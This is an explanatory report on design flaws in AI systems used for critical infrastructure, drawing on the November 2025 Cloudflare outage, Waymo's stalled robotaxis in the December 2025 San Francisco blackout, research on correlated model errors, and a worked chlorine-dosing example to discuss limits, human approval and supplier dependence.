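# Design flaws in AI systems used for critical infrastructure: finding and fixing them before deployment

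## What a design flaw is and where AI is used in essential services

A design flaw in an AI system is a choice or omission in specifying, building, connecting or supervising it that lets foreseeable conditions cause unacceptable harm, even when every part works as specified. Such flaws matter most in critical infrastructure, which includes water, power, transport, communications and other services that a society cannot go without for long. The organisations responsible for these services (infrastructure owners, for short) now use AI to forecast demand, inspect equipment and rank repairs, and in some places to adjust machinery. Some of these systems have flaws that no attacker introduced, such as a missing limit or an operating condition that nobody tested.

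A design flaw in an AI system that helps run essential services can have much worse consequences than one in an office model. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), gives the example of a failed model at a bank, which might send someone a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

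This report uses "AI" broadly. US law defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. This includes machine learning, where software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It also includes large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and agents, which take actions on their own.

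### From sensors to office networks

The US government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. Disrupting them could do debilitating harm to the country's safety, security and economy, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. The notice for the latest draft of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also lists building automation, transport systems and physical access control as OT. Unlike ordinary information technology (IT), which handles information, OT can directly affect physical equipment when it fails. For example, a valve may stay open if its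 controller freezes.

Engineers commonly describe OT using the Purdue model, a stack of levels with the physical process at the bottom and the company's business systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies, gives examples of AI uses at each level, some established and some only potential.

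Level 0 holds the field devices: sensors that measure the process and actuators, such as valves and pump motors, that change it. AI is connected to this level mostly through the sensor readings, which are used to train models at higher levels. Level 1 holds the local controllers. A typical one is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads a few sensors and runs the same routine repeatedly. Some recent controllers also run small pre-trained models that spot odd readings, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state.

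Level 2 is the first level that involves people. Its supervisory systems gather data from the controllers and show it to the operator, who runs the plant or network from a console. Models at this level look for early signs of failing equipment and alert the operator. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings that a model can use to predict which machines will soon need maintenance. Other level 3 models recommend actions to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where language models and agents help with office workflows and analysts can compare OT data with IT data to look for intruders. CISA and its partners place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant.

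The level roughly indicates how many steps lie between a wrong output and a physical effect, but it is a poor guide to how much authority the model has. A model that recommends a new pump setting is advisory if a person decides whether to apply it. If an engineer connects the same output to the controller so that the setting changes without approval, the model is in direct control, whatever its server's level. CISA advises owners to limit direct control without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

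### Flaws, bugs, errors and attacks

An invented example helps to distinguish four things that people often confuse. A water treatment plant uses an AI model to set its chlorine dose. The model reads sensors that measure the water and sends a dose to the dosing pump's controller. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water harmful to drink.

The invented model outputs a chlorine dose slightly higher than the water needs. This is an ordinary model error, a wrong output from a model that is working about as well as its builders could expect. All models make such errors, and they tend to make more as live data move away from their training data, a process called drift.

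Because errors are certain, CISA tells owners to learn in advance where a model fails and how many false alarms it raises for each real event. Even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a fault detector checks one pump every minute and is right 99.9% of the time, raising a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, it raises about 526 false alarms. If the pump fails once that year, the operator sees more than 500 false alarms and one real one.

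A system has a design flaw if it cannot tolerate errors its designers should expect. Suppose nobody set a maximum dose at the invented plant, so the controller passes on whatever dose the model outputs. A small error would have little effect. A large error is rare but foreseeable, and it would send the wrong dose straight into the water even though the model, the controller and the pump all met their specifications. Retraining the model might make large errors rarer, but the flaw would remain because the controller would still have no maximum dose.

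A bug is a mistake in carrying out a design. If the specification for the invented plant had included a maximum dose, but a programmer had entered it in the wrong units, the error would be in the code rather than the design. An attack is a deliberate act, such as falsifying the sensor readings so that the model outputs too high a chlorine dose. A design flaw can cause harm without an attack, but attackers can also exploit flaws, including a missing maximum dose.

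Design flaws and bugs can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a sensor at the invented plant stops reporting and the software treats the missing readings as zero. If the specification told programmers to reject missing readings, this is a bug. If the specification never mentioned them, it is a design flaw, because the designers should have known that sensors sometimes stop reporting. If the specification required only that the software "handle bad data appropriately", either label is defensible, and the designer and the programmer will probably each hold the other responsible.

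A workable test for telling a bug from a design flaw is what the repair has to change. A failure is a bug if correcting the code to match the specification removes the danger, and a design flaw if someone has to rewrite the specification or change what the model connects to, what it may do or who watches it. Some failures need both repairs. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, an unhandled error in code did wide damage because the company's design sent the same faulty file across its whole network. The label matters in practice because it determines who gets the work. A programmer who receives a design flaw as a bug report will often patch only the case in the report.

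### How US agencies divide the risks

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published guidelines on AI for infrastructure owners that sorted the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. These categories come from guidance that CISA's National Risk Management Center issued in December 2023, and GAO sets out their wording. Attacks using AI include tricking staff into revealing sensitive information about a plant. Attacks on AI systems include manipulating a plant's own AI so that it acts harmfully. Failures in design and implementation cover "deficiencies or inadequacies in the planning, structure, implementation, or execution of AI" that lead to harmful malfunctions or unintended behaviour.

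The department's examples of the third group include supply chain vulnerabilities, inconsistent maintenance, too much or too little reliance on AI, brittleness and statistical bias, according to the law firm summary Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*. Brittleness means that a model works well until conditions change a little and then fails badly. Reed's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds autonomy and inscrutability. Inscrutability means that people cannot work out why a model produced a given output. The department kept the same three groups in a later framework on who is responsible for what, described in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

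This third group is broader than "design flaw" as used here. It covers bugs, through the words "implementation" and "execution", and poor maintenance, which can ruin a well-designed system. A model's brittleness becomes a design flaw only when the people who deploy the model make no provision for the conditions in which it fails.

In an April 2024 assessment of AI in energy infrastructure, the US Department of Energy divided the risks into four groups: unintentional failure modes of AI, adversarial attacks against AI, hostile applications of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. The first three match the Homeland Security groups fairly well. Homeland Security includes supply chain vulnerabilities among failures of design and implementation, a category that suits accidental weaknesses better than deliberately planted ones. The Department of Energy lists supply chain compromise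 separately, which probably makes its list more useful for assessing a purchased model, because the supplier is harder to overlook.

Neither division measures the risks, and early attempts to measure them went poorly. GAO examined the 17 assessments that federal agencies had submitted by January 2024, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector. All 17 identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both the size of a harm and its likelihood. Only one gave likelihoods. The agencies had 90 days and incomplete instructions from Homeland Security, so these gaps may reflect the assignment as much as the agencies' work. Still, the assessments left infrastructure owners with a list of things that could go wrong and little idea of how often to expect them.

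### Safety and security

CISA and its partners use "safety" and "security" narrowly. Safety means physical safety, formally called functional safety, which matters because operational technology (OT) controls things that can hurt people or damage property, such as chemical delivery, dams and traffic signals. Security means protecting information and information systems, so that information stays confidential, nobody improperly alters it, and the people who need it can get it. The agencies' guidance doesn't cover fairness, bias or the misuse of AI to produce harmful content, which people elsewhere often discuss as "AI safety".

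One flaw can threaten both safety and security. The invented dosing plant, for example, has no maximum dose. If a sensor fails and gives a nonsensical reading, the model may set a dangerous dose and the pump will deliver it, which is a safety problem. An intruder who can alter the sensor's reading could cause the same dose without touching the pump or the model. Without a limit, a security breach that changes a single number can become a physical danger. A maximum dose enforced outside the model would help in both cases.

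Safety engineers and security specialists can disagree about the same design because an attacker can cause failures together that would rarely coincide by chance. Suppose a plant acts on a reading only when two sensors agree, and each sensor fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years. A safety engineer could reasonably accept that risk, but an intruder who can write to both sensors can make them fail together at any time. An assessment that counts only accidental failures may therefore pass a design that is highly vulnerable to attack. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a well-guarded network does not stop a model from making a large error on its own.

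Remote connections raise the same difficulty. A supplier may want a link to the plant to keep a model up to date, and an outdated model can be a safety risk. But the link also gives attackers a new way in. When owners add AI to OT, CISA is particularly concerned about attack paths that outsiders can reach over the internet.

### How widely infrastructure owners use AI

Official figures on AI use in essential services are limited and mostly count kinds of use. In early 2024, the US federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure sectors identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Most of the common uses involved predictive AI in functions that were already partly automated. Adoption was lower where outputs were more uncertain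 or the logic was more complex, as in forecasting, optimisation and simulation.

That picture is now out of date. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported two main applications at electric utilities by October 2026, forecasting demand and deciding which maintenance to do first. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. All of these uses can be advisory, meaning that the model produces a forecast, a ranking or an answer and an employee decides what to do to the equipment. However, one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Outputs that nobody can audit are one obstacle to wider use.

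The most precise recent numbers come from a July 2026 survey on cybersecurity. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI to protect operational technology (OT), while 7.9% had deployed it for several such functions. Some caution is needed because Nozomi sells OT security products and co-sponsored the survey. The bigger problem is that the 87.7% combines companies already using AI with those only planning to. The 7.9% is the better guide to established use, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies use AI to run pumps or breakers, because detecting a network intruder is a very different task from setting a chlorine dose.

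There seems to be no good count of AI systems that control equipment directly, although CISA and its partners describe controllers that already run small models on the plant floor. They also note that some OT devices now come with AI built in. An owner may therefore acquire a model by replacing a worn-out device, without anyone having decided to adopt AI, and a survey that asks managers about their AI projects could easily miss it. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about where AI use is heading and does not show how many systems act without an operator's approval.

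New York may soon have firmer information on how its utilities use AI. In September 2026, its Public Service Commission took up a requirement for utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year, one of the first of its kind in the country, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports the regulators' reason, which is that increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The reports will be most useful for studying design flaws if utilities have to distinguish models that advise an operator from models that control equipment directly.

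## How one flaw spreads into a wide failure

A model can bring down a service without controlling any equipment. On 18 November 2025, an oversized settings file for a machine-learning model made many websites unreachable for about three hours. A month later, driverless taxis apparently working as specified blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. In each case, the same weakness was present throughout the system, so it caused problems everywhere at once.

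### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, with data centres in hundreds of cities. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a program, or bot, rather than a person. Website owners can use the scores to block bots. The model works from a list of traits, called features, stored in a "feature file". Because bots change tactics quickly, Cloudflare's systems rebuild the file every few minutes and send it to every machine on the network.

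Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the feature file as part of a security improvement. The change let users see details of some underlying tables for the first time. The query that builds the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, so it now returned duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the limit of 200 set by the software on Cloudflare's machines. (The company also says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit those figures.) The limit existed because the software reserved memory in advance. The longer list caused an error that the code did not handle, and the software crashed. From 11:28, visitors to the affected sites got error pages.

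Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so a site that blocked bots would have blocked people too. At a treatment plant, this kind of failure could easily be more dangerous than a crash, because a pump that stops will probably set off an alarm, but one controlled by a meaningless number may not.

Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the system produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on where the query ran. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down at the same time by coincidence, and there had been a recent run of very large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. The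 team took more than two hours to become confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped the new files at 14:24, had a good one in place by 14:30 and restored the last services at 17:06.

The unhandled error is a bug, and the careless query arguably is too, but the design around them made them so damaging. Cloudflare released new software first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, with an automatic return to the old version if anything looked wrong. Changes to settings skipped these safeguards and reached the whole network in seconds. The software also treated files generated by Cloudflare as safe, and when the bot detector failed, the software dropped traffic instead of letting it through without a reliable score. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, acknowledges each of these choices.

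The best evidence that the design mattered more than the bug is a second outage 17 days later. On 5 December, a coding mistake spread by the same instant route and took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Fixing November's code would not have prevented this outage, because the mistake was a different one in a different security tool.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished its repairs. Most settings now go out in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If software receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, it either lets traffic through or stops it, depending on what each product team chose in advance. The company set up backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. It also banned the coding shortcut behind the November crash. Cloudflare expects the same bad file would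 now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own judgement, but the staged releases make it plausible.

Other owners can't copy the settings without checking that they fit their own systems. Keeping the last good file suits a bot detector because the worst result is some unwanted traffic. At the hypothetical dosing plant, the last good chlorine dose might be safe for an hour but dangerous after a storm muddies the river.

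### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many requests came at once, creating a backlog, and some cars stayed stopped until a worker answered.

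Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m. The Voice also reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Company data show 1,593 stoppages. Wang (2026) reported from a city hearing that each lasted at least two minutes (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500 in its summary of the hearing, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars.

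According to the same summary, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had told the state regulator in January that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The number may be small, but a 40-minute ambulance delay is serious.

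Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports his view. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. It began adapting them to the fleet's current size only after this outage. The backlog was therefore a design flaw even without an obvious bug, because power cuts are foreseeable and the cars seem to have followed their specification.

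More staff might not have been enough. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymos. Clearing such a jam means freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately. Smith also suspected, without inside knowledge, that the company had poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. If the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

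Waymo can now send a message to the whole fleet during a regional outage so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation, which should prevent the same backlog. But a single message now changes how every car in the region behaves, and a mistaken one could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed. Waymo would be wise to check these messages as carefully as Cloudflare now checks its feature file.

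### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's safety record is good. Company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general picture. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

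The average combines very different results from different cities. In the same study, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, also cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven with a somewhat different product from the one now on the road.

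Even a perfect crash rate would be little help in understanding the blackout, because crash rates count events one at a time. When traffic lights go dark, some human drivers hesitate and others barge through, so the mistakes of 800 drivers are fairly scattered, but 800 cars that share the same software and remote staff are likely to hesitate for the same reason in the same hour. A car stopped in a junction may never hit anything, so a day of gridlock can leave the crash rate unchanged.

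Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 5 November 2026, when three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Three human drivers might do that if the closure was badly marked, but it is much less of a coincidence when all three cars run the same driving software. California barred the cars from freeways six days later, citing this and a separate incident involving highway patrol cars. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions, so crash statistics probably would not have revealed the problem. An infrastructure owner buying a model needs to know the average error rate, but should also ask how many units could go wrong together and what would happen to the service if they did.

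### How the damage spreads

Both failures began with a shared component. Every Cloudflare machine read the same file, and Waymo's cars relied on the same confirmation rule and the same pool of people. Users often can't see these shared dependencies. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes how someone might lose their email, project software and customer database at once without knowing that all three depend on one provider.

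When an update reaches every machine within seconds, nobody has time to notice a fault before it causes an outage. Sending the update to 1% of machines first limits the damage. Cloudflare had good reason to want its updates out quickly, since a bot detector with old data misses new bots, but after two outages it concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

How far a fault spreads depends on how tightly the system's parts are coupled. Two parts are tightly coupled if one can't keep working, even briefly, without the other. A web page doesn't need a bot score to load, but Cloudflare's newer software could not deliver the page once the scoring module had crashed. Cloudflare's login page had a similar weakness because it used Turnstile, the company's bot-checking tool, which ran on the failing network. As a result, many customers could not log in to change their settings when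 they most needed to. Cloudflare's engineers also lost time because their repair tools could be reached only through security systems that the outage had affected.

An AI system that depends on another service can fail in ways its designers don't control. Waymo's trouble started at a power company. A plant that uses a cloud-hosted model depends on a telecom network and a distant data centre, even if nobody recorded that dependence when the plant bought the system.

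Human backup tends to fail last, because companies size it for ordinary days, when requests for help are rare and arrive at random. In a wide failure, everyone needs help at the same time for the same reason. Cloudflare's computer systems were overloaded in a similar way during the outage. Its error-reporting systems used so much computing power that they slowed the network further, and once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard again.

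### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers usually protect against failure by adding a second unit. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the two units fail for separate reasons. In a common-cause failure, several units fail at once for the same reason. If even a modest share of all failures are of this kind, they can undo most of the benefit of the second unit.

The two sensors described earlier each fail on one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days (0.001 × 0.001).

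Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a bad update. The chance of a shared failure is

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The sensors can still fail separately on the same day, with a probability of 0.0009 × 0.0009, but that adds less than one in a million. The total probability that both fail on a given day is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times higher than if their failures were independent. Both would fail together about once every 27 years instead of once every 2,700.

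A third unit barely helps if the shared cause also hits it. The risk of losing all three stays at about one in 10,000, whereas it would be one in a billion if the failures were independent. Reducing the shared portion of failures from 10% to 1% helps far more, lowering the risk of losing both units in a pair to about one in 91,000. Giving the second unit a different power supply, update schedule or data source usually helps more than buying a third copy of the first.

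The 10% share is hard to determine. Nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 event by watching two units for a year, so engineers have to estimate it by looking for causes that the units have in common. Those causes are difficult to see in AI models because they can lie in training data that the owner has never examined.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

The obvious remedy is to use two different models. Long before language models, software engineers tried something similar by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written programs can still fail together.

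Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for these factors, which makes it harder for a buyer to find two good models that fail differently.

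Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer attracts everyone, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. Forecasting offers a check because events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they move in perfect step. Human forecasters typically fall between 0.1 and 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

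Using different models is still better than using copies of one. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the failures of two agents had a correlation as high as 0.92, and switching one agent to a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons. Choosing a model from a different vendor had no clear additional effect, but the experiment tested only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another, too few to settle the question. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews other research and also treats different vendor names as weak evidence of independence, partly because companies train on overlapping public data.

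*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, for code written by twelve models, majority voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the models had failed independently. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while the best single model reached 0.98. An owner could reasonably choose to buy the best model and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

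An owner who wants several models should choose them by measured behaviour. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used only the outputs of 38 models to estimate how differently they produced their answers. Groups that scored high on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups that scored lower.

All of these experiments used language models, mostly on quizzes, forecasts and code. They provide little evidence of how strongly two models that set chlorine doses would agree, because those are a different kind of model. But if both were trained on records from a single plant that has never flooded, neither has learned from flood data. Adding more models also doesn't fix a flaw in the specification they share. If three different models vote on the dose at the invented plant, the result still goes to a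 pump with no maximum dose.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Pendleton and colleagues extend the worry about shared components from models to companies. In January 2024 they warned against concentrating systems in a handful of cloud providers, and they say several large outages have since confirmed the danger. They see AI becoming concentrated too, with hundreds of billions of dollars in expected investment going to a few private companies. In their view, the risk is greater because AI will gradually displace the workers who could otherwise step in during a failure, and because it depends on the same power, water and telecom services that it increasingly helps to run.

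Buying from two suppliers protects against an outage at one of them, though not against mistakes that both suppliers' models make. But both suppliers may rely on the same company. ThousandEyes lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services that Cloudflare's outage affected, so a utility that paid for both as insurance might have had trouble with both on the same morning.

Independence also has daily drawbacks, though its benefit is rarely needed. During the outage, some organisations restored their sites by redirecting traffic from Cloudflare to their own servers, but the sites lost bot protection and were often slower. When the social network X switched, ThousandEyes measured an increase in network delay from Tokyo from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. That hardly matters for reading posts, but a utility that drops its security filter in an emergency takes a more serious risk.

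Large suppliers can also afford repairs that small owners can't. Few water utilities could spend half a year rebuilding how they release settings, but when Cloudflare did it, all its customers benefited. For a single utility, a big supplier with rare, wide failures may be a better choice than a home-made system with frequent small ones. For a country, wide failures are a greater concern, because neighbouring utilities normally lend each other crews and equipment, and that doesn't work if the same failure has hit all of them. Pendleton and colleagues are persuasive about this national risk, but no individual owner has much reason to pay for reducing it.

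### Why a design flaw is also a security risk

An attacker can make an AI system fail by creating conditions it can't handle, without tampering with the system itself. Anyone who cut the power to San Francisco's traffic lights that December would also have caused Waymos to block fire crews. Shared components make such attacks more attractive, because a trigger that works at one site will probably work at every site with the same product.

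Obscurity used to offer small utilities some protection, because finding their weak points took skilled people a long time and few attackers would have bothered. That is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. After the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

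The models in this test ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show how they would perform in public use. Getting into a simulated network also doesn't show that a model could control a pump. The security company Frenos ran a test more relevant to utilities, asking ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of them produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best American model with downloadable weights did so in 5.2%. The models only wrote plans, and Frenos has an interest in the subject, but the best results are still worrying.

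Sabin also notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. When attacks take fewer resources, attackers make more attempts, including clumsy ones, and each could set off a flaw by accident. At the invented dosing plant, an intruder who didn't know the model was there might carelessly scan the network, knock a sensor offline, and leave the model to set a dose without that sensor's readings.

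## Deciding what the AI may do and what to ask of its supplier

The surest way to keep an AI design flaw out of a plant is to do the job without AI. CISA and its partners tell owners to check whether an established method meets the need before considering newer, more complex ones. The check should cover cost, performance, security, safety and whether the owner can maintain a model once it is running. AI can also add servers, software and security equipment, all of which can fail.

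An AI system should be compared with the service as it runs now, since the present method makes errors too. Suppose the existing controller at the invented treatment plant lets chlorine go outside the operators' target range for 40 hours a year, and an AI model would cut that to 10. The model is better in total hours, but if all 40 hours were slight misses and one of the 10 was a serious overdose, the plant should keep its old controller. Owners therefore need to compare the worst errors as well as the total, which is harder because a year of records may not contain any serious errors.

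### What a list of success measures can miss

To show how an owner might make this choice, CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness, a common score for how productively a machine runs, improves by 10%.

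None of the three measures counts missed failures directly or shows whether warnings arrive 30 days ahead. The only risk in the example is that the company replaces equipment too early, but a missed failure is probably worse, especially if the company has cut back on inspections because it expects a warning. The example also doesn't compare the AI with a simpler tool, such as a vibration alarm, although the guidance recommends doing so. If a vibration alarm alone would cut downtime by 20%, the AI adds only five percentage points.

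Downtime can also fall by luck. Say the company has ten generators and each fails once in five years on average, so it expects two failures a year. Even if the AI does nothing useful, about 41% of years will have one failure or none. If every failure causes the same downtime, downtime in those years will be at least half below the expected level, and the company may well renew the contract.

In this short illustration, the company limits data collection to 80% of network bandwidth, which anyone can measure. It also wants false alarms to be "rare" and failure detection to be "reliable", but a supplier could claim to have met both requirements whatever happened. A limit of "no more than two false alarms per generator per year" would leave much less room for dispute.

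### How much authority to give the model

An owner who still wants AI has to decide what it may do without a person. In order of increasing autonomy, the AI may be allowed to advise, act after approval, act within limits, or act alone.

A model that only advises can't do physical harm until someone follows its advice. It can also run outside the operational technology (OT) network. The plant pushes data out to the model without giving it a persistent connection back in. CISA prefers this arrangement. Advice suits slow decisions, such as which pump to service next month, where a day's delay does little harm. The plant can review the recommendations through its existing process for approving changes.

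When approval is required, the model prepares an action and the plant carries it out only if an operator agrees. This suits infrequent, consequential actions, such as taking a filter out of service, but works badly for frequent ones. The invented plant sets a new dose every five minutes, so an operator would have to approve 96 doses in an eight-hour shift, and most people would soon approve them without looking.

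A model that acts within limits doesn't need a person's approval for each action, but a simple, separate mechanism called an output limiter blocks or corrects any output outside safe bounds. This is the natural choice for quick, routine adjustments, such as the chlorine dose at the hypothetical plant. However, a wrong output within the bounds still gets through. CISA suggests adding points at which a person steps in, for example when a second sensor gives a different reading.

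It is hard to think of an essential service where letting a model act alone is better than having it act within wide limits that a person can change. The argument for letting it act alone is that the right response to an emergency may lie outside any limit that engineers set in advance. For example, regulations from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2014), let utilities raise chlorine in drinking water above the normal maximum for as long as necessary to protect public health from contamination. A fixed limiter would block that increase, but a qualified operator can lift the limit for the emergency, and the same regulations already require utilities to have qualified operators.

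Some companies are nevertheless moving in that direction. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms, and that boards and investors are pushing adoption while testing time shrinks. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, which is a reason to give this account somewhat less weight. For language models at least, CISA and its partners say that plants almost certainly should not use them to make safety decisions.

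The owner should set the AI's authority separately for each action, not once for the whole product. The same software might set the chlorine dose within limits but only advise on when to clean the filters. The owner can also make authority conditional, so that the model loses control of the pump when the water is unlike any it was tested on.

### A specification for the invented dosing plant

The invented dosing model reads the water's flow, turbidity (cloudiness), temperature, and chlorine residual (the chlorine left after some has reacted with germs and dirt). It sets the dose every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. The owner wants to keep the residual between 0.2 and 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Both figures match US drinking-water rules, but neither rule works like a limit in a controller.

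The lower figure appears in *§ 141.72 Disinfection* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The residual in water entering the distribution pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. The invented model sets 48 doses in that time, so a controller that waited for a breach of the rule would react far too late.

The upper figure, 4.0 mg/L, is the maximum for chlorine in EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*. Utilities measure chlorine in the distribution system, and eCFR bases compliance on a running annual average. A plant that averaged 1.5 mg/L all year except for one day at 20 mg/L would still have an annual average of only about 1.55 mg/L. The owner should therefore apply the 4.0 mg/L limit to every valid reading, which is much stricter than the law requires.

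Staying above 0.2 mg/L doesn't guarantee that the germs are dead, either. Disinfection depends on the residual multiplied by the contact time in minutes, and eCFR lists the product that unfiltered systems need to inactivate 99.9% of the parasite *Giardia*. At 10°C and a pH of 7, this takes 112 minutes with a residual of 1.0 mg/L and 520 minutes with a residual of 0.2 mg/L.

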